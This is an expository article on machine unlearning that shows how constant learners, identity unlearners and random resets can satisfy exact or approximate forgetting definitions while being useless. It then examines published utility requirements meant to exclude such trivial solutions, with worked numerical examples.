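# Trivial solutions in machine unlearning: why forgetting must be measured together with retained performance

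## What machine unlearning promises and what is measured

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that aims to make a trained model behave as if chosen data had never been in its training set. Deleting a customer's record from a database does not change the models already trained on it, and those models may still reveal something about the customer. Each training example slightly changes many of a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, so nobody can find a single example in the model and delete it. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data does remove it, but requires a full training run. Most research on unlearning looks for a way to get the same result with less computation.

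### Why people want data removed

Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015 in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. One of their reasons was privacy, since an attacker could infer a patient's genetic markers with up to 75 percent accuracy from a model that sets doses of the drug warfarin and some demographic information. Another was security, since attackers can plant false examples in the training data of a malware detector or spam filter. They also gave an everyday example, in which a member of their laboratory lent a laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". The owner kept getting news about the show on their phone, even after deleting the search record.

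The law has since become the usual motive. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to make companies erase their personal data. Researchers often take the article to cover models trained on the data too, although Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still disputed.

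Withdrawn consent raises the same problem in medical research. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an email from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. The email asked researchers to stop using the data of participants who had withdrawn. By then researchers had trained thousands of models on the collection.

Copyright and safety later became reasons for unlearning too. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) lists this as one of six places where unlearning might help providers comply with the Act. Developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge from models, such as knowledge about biological weapons. Their goal is then to remove an ability,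 whatever training data it came from, rather than to delete a particular record on request.

### Exact unlearning

The learner, A, is the training algorithm, which takes a dataset S and returns a model, A(S). The forget set, F, holds the training examples that someone wants removed, and the retain set, S \ F, holds the rest. The unlearner, U, takes the trained model and the forget set and returns an updated model, U(A(S), F). The standard of comparison is the retrained reference, A(S \ F), the model the same learner produces from the retain set alone.

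Cao and Yang compared the two models by their predictions. They ran both on a set of test inputs and counted how often the answers agreed, a measure they called completeness. Randomness complicates this. Most learners start from random parameters and shuffle their data, so two honest retraining runs already disagree on some inputs. Cao and Yang accepted agreement with any one of the possible retrained systems. Ginart and colleagues replaced this with a condition on probabilities, which they stated for the deletion of one example and which later authors extended to whole forget sets:

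U(A(S), F) =d A(S \ F)

The sign "=d" means "has the same probability distribution as". Training on the full dataset and then unlearning F must produce each possible model with the same probability as training on only the retain set. This must hold for every dataset and every forget set. An unlearner that meets this condition performs exact unlearning.

Unlearning can sometimes match retraining with little computation. Suppose a learner stores the average age of a group and the number of people in it. Four people aged 20, 30, 40 and 70 have an average age of 40. When the oldest asks to be removed, the unlearner computes (4 × 40 − 70) / 3 = 30, the same result as retraining on the other three. Cao and Yang's method similarly rewrites a learner so that the model depends on a few stored sums, then subtracts the deleted example's contribution from each sum. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious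 JavaScript, retraining took more than a day and unlearning took less than a second.

Papers differ over what the unlearner may use. Ginart and colleagues give it the model and the whole dataset, whereas *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) allows it only the model and the forget set. An unlearner with the retain set can always satisfy the formula perfectly by discarding the old model and retraining, so Ginart and colleagues treat deletion as a problem of computational efficiency. Across six datasets, their two algorithms for clustering (sorting data points into groups) handled deletions on average more than 100 times faster than a standard method and produced clusters of similar quality.

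Under exact unlearning, the model should have the same error rate on the forget set as the retrained reference, and that rate may be low. A model that never saw one particular photograph of a cat will probably still recognise the cat, because it learned from other photographs. Many practical methods instead raise the model's error on the forget set step by step, with no target rate. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) explains that these methods have no way to detect when to stop, so they go too far on some examples and not far enough on others. Going too far can itself leak information, since an unusually bad answer may reveal that the example was in the training set.

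### Approximate unlearning and how evaluators test it

For deep neural networks the only known way to unlearn exactly is to retrain all or part of the model. Approximate unlearning therefore asks only that the two distributions be close, within a bound set by two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For every set of models O:

Pr[U(A(S), F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S \ F) ∈ O] + δ

Pr[A(S \ F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(S), F) ∈ O] + δ

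The set O can be anything, such as all models that label a certain photograph correctly. The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a fixed extra allowance. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes δ as a ceiling on the probability that the ratio limit fails. Suppose retraining produces a model in O one time in ten, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The first inequality then caps the unlearner's probability of producing a model in O at about 0.12, and the second keeps it above about 0.08. When both parameters are zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning. When ε = 5, the guarantee is very weak, because the probabilities may differ by a factor of almost 150.

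Guo and colleagues show that an unlearned model's parameters can be close to those of a model retrained without the deleted example and still reveal that the example was used in training. They take a linear model in which each weight differs from zero only if the corresponding example was in the training set. An unlearner that shrinks the first weight almost to zero brings the model very near the retrained reference, but anyone who inspects that weight can still tell that the first example was there.

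The definition has several variants, so readers should check which one a reported guarantee uses. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) compares the two models' predictions on each input instead of the models themselves. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* runs the unlearner on the retrained model with an empty deletion request and uses the result as the comparison model.

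Both inequalities take their form from differential privacy, an older standard for algorithms that handle personal data. A learner is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one example, its output distributions on the two obey the same kind of bound. This guarantee concerns the learner alone and limits how much any single example can affect the model. Guo and colleagues point out that such a learner needs no real removal step for a single example, since the unlearner can return the model unchanged and still meet the bound. A learner can also allow exact removal without being private. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its training examples and answers by looking up the closest one, so it is not private, but deleting an example from its store removes that example's influence completely. Guo and colleagues observed in 2019 that most differentially private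 models lose significant accuracy even at large ε. Protecting a group of examples also takes more noise than protecting one.

Proofs of approximate unlearning exist mostly for simple models. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, describes the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods as still poorly understood. Evaluations of unlearning in neural networks therefore rely largely on tests.

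The best-known tests are membership inference tests, in which a simulated attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training set. The attacker exploits the fact that models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. Georgiev and colleagues describe a demanding version called U-LiRA, in which the evaluator picks either a forgotten example or one the model never saw, with equal odds, and the attacker must tell which it was from the unlearned model's output. If unlearning worked, the attacker does little better than chance.

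Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) estimate ε from the error rates of an attacker who tries to tell unlearned models from retrained ones (*Are we making progress in unlearning?*). With δ at zero, an attacker who mistakes each kind of model for the other 30 percent of the time implies an ε of about 0.85, and one who does so half the time implies an ε of zero. A weak attacker makes any unlearning method look good, so they try many decision rules and keep the one that separates the models best.

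A ruined model can pass one test and fail the other. Georgiev and colleagues note that an unlearner that turns the input model into a random classifier passes U-LiRA, because the classifier behaves the same way on forgotten and unseen examples. Comparing the classifier with the retrained reference reveals the damage, provided the reference performs reasonably well.

### Forgetting, utility and cost

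An evaluation can report three quantities. Forgetting is how closely the unlearned model matches one trained without the forget set, utility is how well the model still does its task, and the third is how much computation unlearning takes compared with retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues considered all three in a 2023 competition that drew 1,121 teams. Entrants started with a model trained to estimate age from photographs of faces and had to make it forget some of the people in its training data. The organisers estimated forgetting from the attacks just described and utility from accuracy on the retain set and on test data. They limited each method to roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would take.

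The formula for exact unlearning contains only the first of these quantities. It has no term for computation, which is why retraining from scratch satisfies it. It also has no term for utility, such as a correct label, a loss or a test score, because it compares two models only with each other and not with the task. This gap goes back to the beginning of the field. Cao and Yang proposed two measures, completeness and speed, and wrote that completeness "does not depend on the correctness of prediction results". If the unlearned and retrained systems give the same wrong answer, completeness does not fall. This was reasonable for their purposes, since they applied unlearning to recommendation and detection systems that could be judged on their existing tasks.

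In ordinary use the retrained reference is a good model, so an unlearned model that matches it is also good. Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 again, and suppose the retrained reference averages 90 percent accuracy over many training runs. The unlearned model must then average at least about 80 percent. But if the reference averages only 10 percent, the same inequalities limit the unlearned model to about 12 percent. The definition requires the unlearned model to be only about as useful as the retrained reference, even if the reference is useless. A learner that ignores its data, paired with an unlearner that changes nothing, therefore satisfies the definition perfectly.

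### Unlearning without a retrained reference

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes away the influence of particular training data, from suppression, which stops a model from producing particular content. The formulas above describe removal, but much of the work on language models uses "unlearning" to mean suppression. Suppression usually has no retrained reference, because retraining a large language model is often prohibitively expensive and it is often unclear which data to leave out. Knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule, for example, may be spread over many documents that each look harmless. Removal does not guarantee suppression. A model retrained without a certain phone number might still generate it, having learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like.

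Researchers define unlearning differently. Marino and colleagues use the term only for methods that change a model's parameters. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, also include instructing a model to decline questions on a topic, but they warn that the model still holds the knowledge and that an attacker may recover it.

Evaluators measure suppression differently from removal. A common test of suppression is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks, which the model answers before and after unlearning. The "forget set" is often a collection of documents or questions about a topic, whether or not those texts were in the training data. Without a retrained model for comparison, evaluators usually look for a fall in the score towards chance, which is 25 percent on questions with four options. They check retained abilities with general tests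 such as MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. This second check matters more for suppression than for removal, because a model that has lost its general abilities will also score near chance on the hazardous questions.

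## How a learner that ignores its data passes exact unlearning

A constant learner returns the same model whatever data it receives. It forms a trivial pair with an identity unlearner, which returns its input model unchanged.

### The proof

Let h₀ be any fixed model, such as a classifier that answers "cat" for every photograph. Define the learner by A(S) = h₀ for every dataset S, and the unlearner by U(h, F) = h for every model h and every forget set F. Then:

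1. A(S) = h₀, because the learner returns h₀ on every dataset.
2. U(A(S), F) = U(h₀, F) = h₀, because the unlearner returns its input.
3. A(S \ F) = h₀, because S \ F is also a dataset.
4. Therefore U(A(S), F) = A(S \ F).

No step of the proof depends on what S and F contain, so it also covers long sequences of deletions and the deletion of the whole dataset. Identical models have identical distributions, so the pair also meets the approximate definition, with ε = 0 and δ = 0. Unlearning requires no computation or stored data.

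The proof also works for a learner that behaves randomly. Suppose the learner draws its model from a distribution P that does not depend on the data, as when someone gives a neural network random starting parameters and never trains it. For every set of models O:

Pr[U(A(S), F) ∈ O] = Pr[A(S) ∈ O] = P(O) = Pr[A(S \ F) ∈ O]

The first equality holds because the unlearner changes nothing, and the other two hold because the learner draws from P on any dataset. Two separate draws will almost never produce the same network, but exact unlearning requires only that their distributions be equal, and they are.

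Published definitions allow this construction. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) defines a learning algorithm as a map from datasets to models, which includes constant maps, and calls an unlearner exact if and only if its output has the same distribution as the retrained model. Ginart and colleagues require a learning algorithm to process every data point at least once, but a learner can comply by reading each example and then returning h₀. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah, Mai and colleagues, 2021) is stricter and requires any information saved alongside the model to match as well. A trivial pair that saves nothing still passes, but a constant learner that kept a copy of its dataset would fail because the identity unlearner would leave the deleted examples in the copy.

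In *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) define "computational deletion capacity" as the largest number of examples that an unlearner can remove within a given time. They note that one could maximise it by "outputting a data-independent model", so they study it together with a limit on error.

Unlike the trivial pair, a useful learner usually has to store extra information to pass exact unlearning. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) cites a proof that exact unlearning for some simple kinds of model, including linear classifiers, requires storing the entire dataset. An example in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* helps explain why. A learner separates negative from positive examples on a line by returning the leftmost positive example. Two datasets can share that example but differ in the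 next positive one, so retraining without the shared example produces a different model for each dataset. An unlearner that receives only the original model and the forget set has the same input in both cases, so it cannot match both retrained models.

The paper proves a lower bound on how much extra information about its training data a model must store to support such deletions. The bound rises with how unpredictable the retrained models are across different requests, so unlearning is hard only to the extent that the learner's output depends on its data. A constant learner produces the same model every time it is retrained, so for it the bound is zero.

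### A worked example

Suppose the data are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the request is to delete 8. The model is a single number, used as the prediction for every data point, and its error is the average squared distance between that number and the data points.

The mean learner returns 5 on the full data and 4, the mean of 2, 4 and 6, when retrained without the 8. Exact subtraction passes because it computes (4 × 5 − 8) / 3 = 4, while the identity unlearner fails because it leaves the model at 5. A constant learner that always returns 0 passes with the same identity unlearner, because retraining doesn't change its output.

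| Learner | Unlearner | Trained model | After unlearning | Retrained reference | Exact? | Mean squared error on 2, 4, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Subtraction | 5 | 4 | 4 | Yes | 2.67 |
| Mean | Identity | 5 | 5 | 4 | No | 3.67 |
| Constant 0 | Identity | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 18.67 |

The constant's error on the retained data is (4 + 16 + 36) / 3 = 18.67, seven times the mean's error of (4 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 2.67. It is also about five times the error of the procedure that failed.

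The pair would pass exact unlearning with any constant in place of 0. A learner that always returns c has an error of 2.67 + (c − 4)² on these three points. At c = 1,000 the error is about 992,000, and the pair still passes. At c = 4 the learner is as accurate as the mean, but it would be less accurate on data with a different mean.

### Which trivial solution passes which definition

The definition used so far, the retraining form, compares the unlearned model with A(S \ F). The empty-request form compares it with U(A(S \ F), ∅), where ∅ is a request to delete nothing.

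Many unlearners add random noise to hide any remaining traces of the forget set. The mean learner is deterministic, so its retrained reference is exactly 4, and an unlearner that returns 4 plus noise can never match it in distribution. The empty-request form solves this by passing the reference through the same unlearner, which adds the same noise to both sides.

This change allows a trivial solution even when the learner works correctly. Suppose the mean learner returns the correct mean, but the unlearner discards whatever model it receives and always returns 0. The unlearner fails the retraining form, which compares 0 with 4, but passes the empty-request form, which compares 0 with 0. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* points out that an unlearner that always returns the same distribution satisfies the empty-request form whatever its inputs, so it adds a separate utility requirement.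 Resetting a properly trained neural network to random parameters likewise fails the retraining form, because the reference is a trained network, but passes the empty-request form.

An unlearner can also fail the empty-request form for reasons unrelated to the deleted data. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) describes an unlearner that returns one fixed output for an empty request and a different one for any other request. Neither output contains information about the forget set, yet the unlearner fails no matter which learner it is paired with.

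| Learner | Unlearner | Retraining form | Empty-request form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | Identity | Passes (0 against 0) | Passes (0 against 0) |
| Mean | Identity | Fails (5 against 4) | Fails (5 against 4) |
| Mean | Always returns 0 | Fails (0 against 4) | Passes (0 against 0) |
| Mean | Returns 0 for an empty request, otherwise 1 | Fails (1 against 4) | Fails (1 against 0) |

The two forms coincide for an identity unlearner, which is exact only if the learner ignores its data. If the identity unlearner is exact for every request, then A(S) has the same distribution as A(S \ F) for every F. When F is the whole dataset, S \ F is empty, so for every S, A(S) has the same distribution as A(∅), the learner's output on no data.

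A more permissive definition covers both forms. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) requires only that there be some "certifying algorithm" that never sees the forget set and whose output is close to the unlearned model. This algorithm can be the learner itself, which gives the retraining form, or the unlearner run on an empty request, which gives the other form and is the paper's main choice. A reset to random parameters therefore passes for every learner, because the reset can serve as its own certifying algorithm.

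Under this definition, a guarantee can be so general that the trained model stops mattering. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proves this for any unlearner whose guarantee holds for every learner at once. The proof uses a learner that is constant on some datasets only:

1. Take any learner A, any dataset S and an example x that is not in S.
2. Build a second learner, B, that returns a dummy model with every parameter at zero if its data include x, and otherwise does what A does.
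3. Train B on S and request the deletion of F. The unlearner receives the properly trained model A(S).
4. Train B on S together with x, and request the deletion of F together with x. The unlearner receives the dummy.
5. The retain set is S \ F in both cases, so both outputs must be close to whatever the certifying algorithm returns on S \ F, and therefore close to each other.

The unlearner must therefore produce nearly the same result from a dummy as from a trained model, so it cannot do better than retraining. Gunn concludes that earlier methods with proofs this general are "essentially re-training in disguise" wherever the proofs apply. The guarantee holds whether such an unlearner rebuilds a good model from the retain set or returns noise, so Gunn warns against relying on certified unlearning without also analysing correctness.

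### Resetting a model in a guessing game

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning through a cryptography-style game. An adversary chooses a dataset. A challenger trains a model on it and gives the adversary the model and full descriptions of the learner and the unlearner. The adversary then chooses a forget set. The challenger produces the unlearned model and a freshly retrained reference, and gives the adversary both in random order. An unlearner passes if no efficient adversary can tell which is which noticeably more than half the time.

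An unlearner that returns a new model with random weights fails under the rules of the game whenever the learner is any good, although the same paper calls it a trivial solution and adds conditions on utility and cost to exclude it. The challenger trains the reference model on the retain set, and the adversary can test both candidates on the same data. An untrained network that sorts images into ten classes gets about 10 percent right, while a trained one does far better, so the adversary wins almost every time.

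This reading is supported by the paper's next remark, that an unlearner can pass only if its models are about as useful as the references, since the adversary could otherwise use the difference in usefulness to tell them apart. A reset meets this condition only if training adds nothing, meaning the learner ignores its data. The remark about resetting would be correct for the empty-request form.

A constant learner that always returns the same h₀ passes the game with an identity unlearner, because both candidates are h₀. The randomized trivial pair satisfies exact unlearning but fails the game. Suppose the learner ignores its data and flips a coin to return 0 or 10. The identity unlearner leaves the original model unchanged, and the adversary has a copy of that model. Half the time the reference differs from the copy, so the adversary recognises the unlearned model at once. The rest of the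 time the candidates are identical and the adversary must guess, which gives it an overall success rate of 75 percent.

Brimhall and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic unlearner can pass this game if the learner is random, because the adversary can run the unlearner on the original model and look for the matching output. The coin-flipping learner, which returns a random constant, passes if the unlearner resets the model by flipping the coin again, but fails if the unlearner does nothing.

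Unlearning methods designed for useful models did worse in this game than a constant model would. Brimhall and colleagues tested four such methods on image classifiers, with 128 trials for each size of forget set. The adversary identified the unlearned model more than 60 percent of the time at every size, and in every trial where the forget set was an entire class of images.

### Learners that partly ignore their data

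A learner can partly ignore its data, even if nobody would train a constant model. Designers often have a reason to choose such a learner, since a model that depends less on each example needs less correction when someone deletes one.

Suppose the mean learner rounds its answer to the nearest multiple of 5. On 2, 4, 6 and 8 it returns 5. After 8 is deleted, the mean of the remaining data is 4, which also rounds to 5. The identity unlearner failed earlier because it left the model at 5 when retraining gave 4. It now passes with the same output because retraining also gives 5. The error on the retained data is 3.67, compared with 2.67 without rounding. If the learner rounds to the nearest multiple of 20 instead, it returns 0 on every subset of these data, so it behaves like the constant learner in the earlier example.

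Ginart and colleagues use rounding in one of their two fast clustering algorithms, quantized k-means. Ordinary k-means looks for k centres by assigning each data point to its nearest centre, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating. The quantized version also rounds every centre to the nearest point of a randomly shifted grid. When asked to delete a data point, the unlearner checks whether the rounded centres would have changed at any step without it. It retrains from scratch if they would have, or if the deleted point was one of the randomly chosen starting centres. Otherwise it keeps the existing centres, and unlearning is still exact.

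The grid spacing controls how often retraining happens. Ginart and colleagues call it ε, which has nothing to do with the ε of approximate unlearning. They prove that the algorithm handles m deletions from d-dimensional data in an expected time of

O(m² d^(5/2) / ε)

so doubling the spacing halves the bound. Removing one point from a large cluster shifts the cluster's average only slightly, and a slight shift seldom carries a centre into the next cell of the grid, especially when the cells are wide. The size of the dataset does not appear in the bound, because a larger dataset takes longer to retrain but needs retraining proportionally less often.

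The guarantee on quality, by contrast, weakens as ε grows. Clustering loss is the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. The bound on this loss for quantized k-means equals the bound for ordinary k-means plus a term proportional to ε and another proportional to ε².

In their experiments, Ginart and colleagues chose the spacing by a rule of thumb, and the drop in quality was mostly small. Compared with ordinary k-means, loss rose by 1.4 to 15.8 percent across the six datasets. Agreement between the clusters and the true labels fell on three datasets and rose on the other three. Training once and then handling 1,000 deletions was 2 to 584 times faster than retraining after each deletion. The largest speedup was on a set of about a million network traffic records, where loss rose by 1.8 percent. The smallest was on MNIST, a set of 784-dimensional images of handwritten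 digits, where speed little more than doubled and loss rose by 11 percent.

When they varied the spacing ε, the loss grew rapidly on all six datasets as ε approached 1. They measured running time across spacings on only one dataset, where deletion became slower as ε approached 0. The data lie between 0 and 1 in every dimension, so at a spacing of 1 each coordinate of a centre can round to at most two values. The algorithm performs exact unlearning at all these spacings, so comparing them only on exactness and speed would favour the coarsest grid.

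### How few retrainings a useful learner can manage

Ullah and colleagues treat quantized k-means as a special case of a general trade-off. They measure a learner's stability by ρ (rho), the most that changing one example can alter the probability of any outcome. If ρ is 0.01, the learner's output distributions before and after the change overlap by at least 99 percent. An unlearner can in principle use this overlap to keep the existing model on all but about 1 percent of requests and still be exact.

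For a broad class of learning problems in which the loss is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the parameters, they construct such a pair. It retrains on about a fraction ρ of requests. Up to constant factors, its error above the best achievable on the training data is at most

1 / √(ρn)

where n is the number of examples and an error of 1 is what a constant model can always achieve. (A second bound is better when the model has few parameters.) With a million examples, retraining on one request in a hundred keeps the error at about 0.01. Retraining on one in ten thousand allows an error of about 0.1, and one in a million allows an error of about 1, which is no guarantee at all.

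Better algorithms can improve on these figures only up to a point. Ullah and colleagues prove that for every learner with stability ρ, there is some problem on which its error is at least on the order of the smaller of 1 and 1/(ρn). Once ρ falls below about 1/n, the learner's worst-case error is no better than that of an algorithm that "outputs a constant regardless of the problem instance". At ρ = 1/n, the unlearning algorithm retrains on average about once in n deletions, enough to empty the dataset. This is a worst-case result, so a very stable learner may still do well on an easy problem. At ρ = 0, however, the learner's output distribution cannot depend on the data, whatever the problem.

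### Private learners that ignore deletion requests

A developer can also train a differentially private model and then ignore removal requests, which Allouah and colleagues call "lazy" differential privacy. Ginart and colleagues mention the same idea but point out that the developer must decide during training how many deletions the noise should cover.

Whether a lazy learner can be useful depends on how strict the unlearning requirement is. Brimhall and colleagues consider a model that adds fresh noise to each answer, paired with an unlearner that returns the model unchanged. They analyze the pair using a version of their game in which the adversary can query the two candidates but not inspect their parameters. The adversary's advantage over guessing must be "negligible", which in cryptography means that it shrinks faster than one divided by any power of a security parameter. They show that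 the pair passes only if the privacy parameters ε and δ are also negligible. If negligible means 2⁻¹²⁸, a typical level in cryptography, ε can be at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

They then argue that such a model must be useless:

1. The unlearned model is the original model with fresh noise, so the two are indistinguishable and equally useful.
2. The unlearned model must also be indistinguishable from the retrained reference, whatever forget set the adversary chooses.
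3. The adversary may choose the entire dataset, and the reference is then a model trained on nothing.
4. The original model is therefore no more useful than an untrained one.

This is the earlier argument about the identity unlearner, with "indistinguishable" in place of "equal in distribution". The conclusion holds even if deleting the whole dataset at once is forbidden, because if every single deletion leaves the answers almost unchanged, so does a chain of single deletions that ends with no data.

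The argument weakens as ε grows. With δ = 0, one deletion can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so n deletions can change it by at most e^(nε). For a thousand examples and ε = 0.000001, the limit is about 1.001, so the trained model is almost indistinguishable from an untrained one. For ε = 1, the limit is e^1000, which rules out nothing. The trained model therefore has to be close to an untrained one only when ε is far below 1/n, which is also roughly the threshold in the result of Ullah and colleagues. Private models in ordinary use have a much larger ε.

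Brimhall and colleagues limit their conclusion in two further ways. The conclusion concerns noise in a model's answers and may not extend to models trained privately. It also assumes that the adversary can ask more questions as the security parameter grows, whereas most systems that give private answers allow only a fixed number.

An unlearner can also add the noise itself, after the deletion request. Koloskova and colleagues describe a simple baseline that shrinks the model's parameter vector, if necessary, to a length (norm) of at most C, and then adds random noise with variance 8C² ln(1.25/δ) / ε² to each parameter. For C = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of about 9.7, while the whole vector had a length of at most 1 before the noise was added. Halving ε doubles this standard deviation. Koloskova and colleagues describe the baseline as theoretically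 sound but often poor in practice, and design their own method to need less noise. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) also notes that as the noise increases, the model depends less on its training data and may perform worse.

### Why exact unlearning preserves the learner's quality

All the exact cases follow from one property of probability distributions. Let u be any measure of utility, such as accuracy on test data. If two random models have the same distribution, then u has the same average for both:

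E[u(U(A(S), F))] = E[u(A(S \ F))]

Under the retraining form of exact unlearning, the unlearned model is therefore as good or as bad, on average, as the one the learner produces by retraining. The empty-request form guarantees less, because the right-hand side becomes E[u(U(A(S \ F), ∅))], which also depends on the unlearner. An unlearner that destroys the model lowers both sides, so the model can be useless after unlearning even if the learner is excellent.

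## Writing a utility requirement that rules out useless solutions

An unlearning method should forget the data, keep the model useful and cost less than retraining. If a definition drops any one of these requirements, a trivial solution satisfies the other two:

| Solution | Forgets? | Useful? | Cheaper than retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant learner, identity unlearner | Yes | No | Yes |
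| Useful learner, retraining from scratch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Useful learner, identity unlearner | No | Yes | Yes |

Ullah and colleagues therefore require exact unlearning, a short running time and sufficiently accurate models together. Allouah and colleagues define a utility deletion capacity alongside the computational one described earlier. It is the largest number of examples that an unlearner can remove while the model's error stays below a limit. Retraining from scratch maximises this capacity, because the measure does not limit computation. Allouah and colleagues consider only pairs of learning and unlearning algorithms that satisfy approximate unlearning, which rules out leaving a useful model unchanged.

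Utility is the hardest of the three requirements to write down. Several published conditions appear to require a useful model, but the trivial pair still satisfies them.

### Conditions that compare models with each other

In *Descent-to-Delete* (2020), Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi study models that must handle a long series of updates to their data. They call a method (α, β)-accurate if, after every update i, the model hᵢ is nearly as good as the best possible model for the current data Dᵢ:

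Pr[L(hᵢ, Dᵢ) − min L(h, Dᵢ) > α] < β

Here L is the loss, and the minimum is over all allowed models h. The probability that the loss exceeds this minimum by more than α must be below β.

Mercuri and colleagues attribute their definition of (α, β)-accuracy to the same paper, but they replace the best possible model with the retrained one, hᵢ*:

Pr[L(hᵢ, Dᵢ) − L(hᵢ*, Dᵢ) > α] < β

This change allows the trivial pair to pass. In the earlier example, someone deletes 8 from the data 2, 4, 6 and 8. The constant learner that returns 0 has a loss of 18.67 on the remaining data, and so does its retrained version. The difference is zero, so the pair passes for any positive α. The original definition compares the loss of 18.67 with 2.67, the loss of the mean, so the pair fails for any α below 16.

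The version with the retrained model is still useful once the learner is known to be good, because it measures how much accuracy an unlearner loses compared with retraining.

Brimhall and colleagues propose a condition meant specifically to exclude trivial solutions:

|util(M_o) − util(M_c)| < ε

M_o is the original model, M_c is the retrained reference, and ε is a small tolerance unrelated to the ε of approximate unlearning. A constant learner produces the same model both times, so the difference is again zero.

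This condition does not involve the unlearned model, so it cannot exclude an unlearner that resets the model to random weights, which is the trivial solution the paper describes just before stating the condition. The guessing game has to exclude that unlearner. Even with both requirements in place, the original, retrained and unlearned models can all be equally useless.

A utility requirement can also reject a correct method. Suppose a classifier is 90 percent accurate on each of ten equally common classes, and someone asks to delete one class. The reference model, retrained without that class, never predicts it, so its overall accuracy is about 81 percent. A requirement that allows accuracy to drop by less than nine percentage points would reject even this model, unless the evaluator measures utility only on the other nine classes.

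Brimhall and colleagues add a condition that, as printed, requires unlearning to take more computation than retraining. This would exclude every fast method, so the inequality is presumably backwards. Even with the inequality reversed, a constant learner can pass by reading all its data before returning its fixed model, because an unlearning step that does nothing then takes less computation than retraining.

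The same paper defines "meaningful" utility as anything above the average utility of an untrained model, but the condition does not use this definition. Adding it would exclude many constant learners but not all. If 95 percent of emails are legitimate, a filter that accepts every email is 95 percent accurate and would still pass, because an untrained network that guesses at random is right only about half the time. The minimum utility should therefore be higher than the best constant model can reach.

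### Conditions on the unlearner alone

Under the empty-request form, an unlearner that always returns 0 passes even when the learner is good. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* excludes this solution by requiring an empty request to leave a model almost unchanged. For every model w and every distance r:

Pr[distance(U(w, ∅), w) > r] ≤ Γ(r)

For each distance r, the function Γ (gamma) sets a cap in advance on the probability that the unlearner moves the model farther than r. An unlearner that always returns 0 moves the model 4 a distance of 4 and the model 1,000 a distance of 1,000. If models can be arbitrarily large, this unlearner satisfies the condition only when Γ(r) = 1 for every r, which is the same as having no cap.

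The condition allows unlearners that add noise. An unlearner that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of d parameters typically moves the model by about σ√d, which is 1 when σ = 0.01 and d = 10,000. Γ can then be small only at distances greater than σ√d.

An identity unlearner returns every model unchanged, so it satisfies the condition with Γ(r) = 0 for every r, whatever the learner, and the trivial pair therefore passes. The paper calls this condition utility, but the condition concerns only the distance between two models, not how well either performs a task.

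Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, use a stricter version called laziness, in which an empty request must leave the model exactly as it was. (The "lazy" private learners described earlier ignore real requests as well.) Laziness lets them prove that if an unlearner that stores no extra information has a guarantee of ε for one request, it has a guarantee of kε after k requests, provided the requests together stay within its limit. The identity unlearner is lazy, so this assumption does not exclude the trivial pair either.

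### Accuracy floors tied to the task

In 2021 Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, introduced a requirement that does exclude it. They measure utility by excess risk, which is a model's expected loss on new data minus the lowest loss any allowed model could reach. Write R(h) for the expected loss of model h on new data and R* for the lowest possible value. The deletion capacity of a learner and unlearner is the largest m for which

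E[max R(U(A(S), F)) − R*] ≤ 0.01

where the maximum is over all forget sets F of at most m examples. The requirement thus covers the most damaging choice of examples to delete. Deletion capacity is defined only for pairs that satisfy approximate unlearning in its empty-request form.

Sekhari and colleagues illustrate the problem with coin flips, recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The model is a single number w, and its loss is the squared distance from w to a new flip. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the excess risk of w is (w − p)².

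Suppose a fair coin gives 500 heads in 1,000 flips, and someone deletes only heads. The mean learner with exact subtraction returns 0.5 at first. After 100 deletions it returns 400/900, or about 0.444, with an excess risk of 0.003. Its excess risk stays below 0.01 for up to 166 deletions.

A learner that always returns 0.5 has no excess risk on a fair coin, however many flips someone deletes. The trivial pair therefore has a better deletion capacity on that coin than exact subtraction from a sensible learner. On a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, however, the same learner has an excess risk of 0.16 and fails the utility requirement before any deletion.

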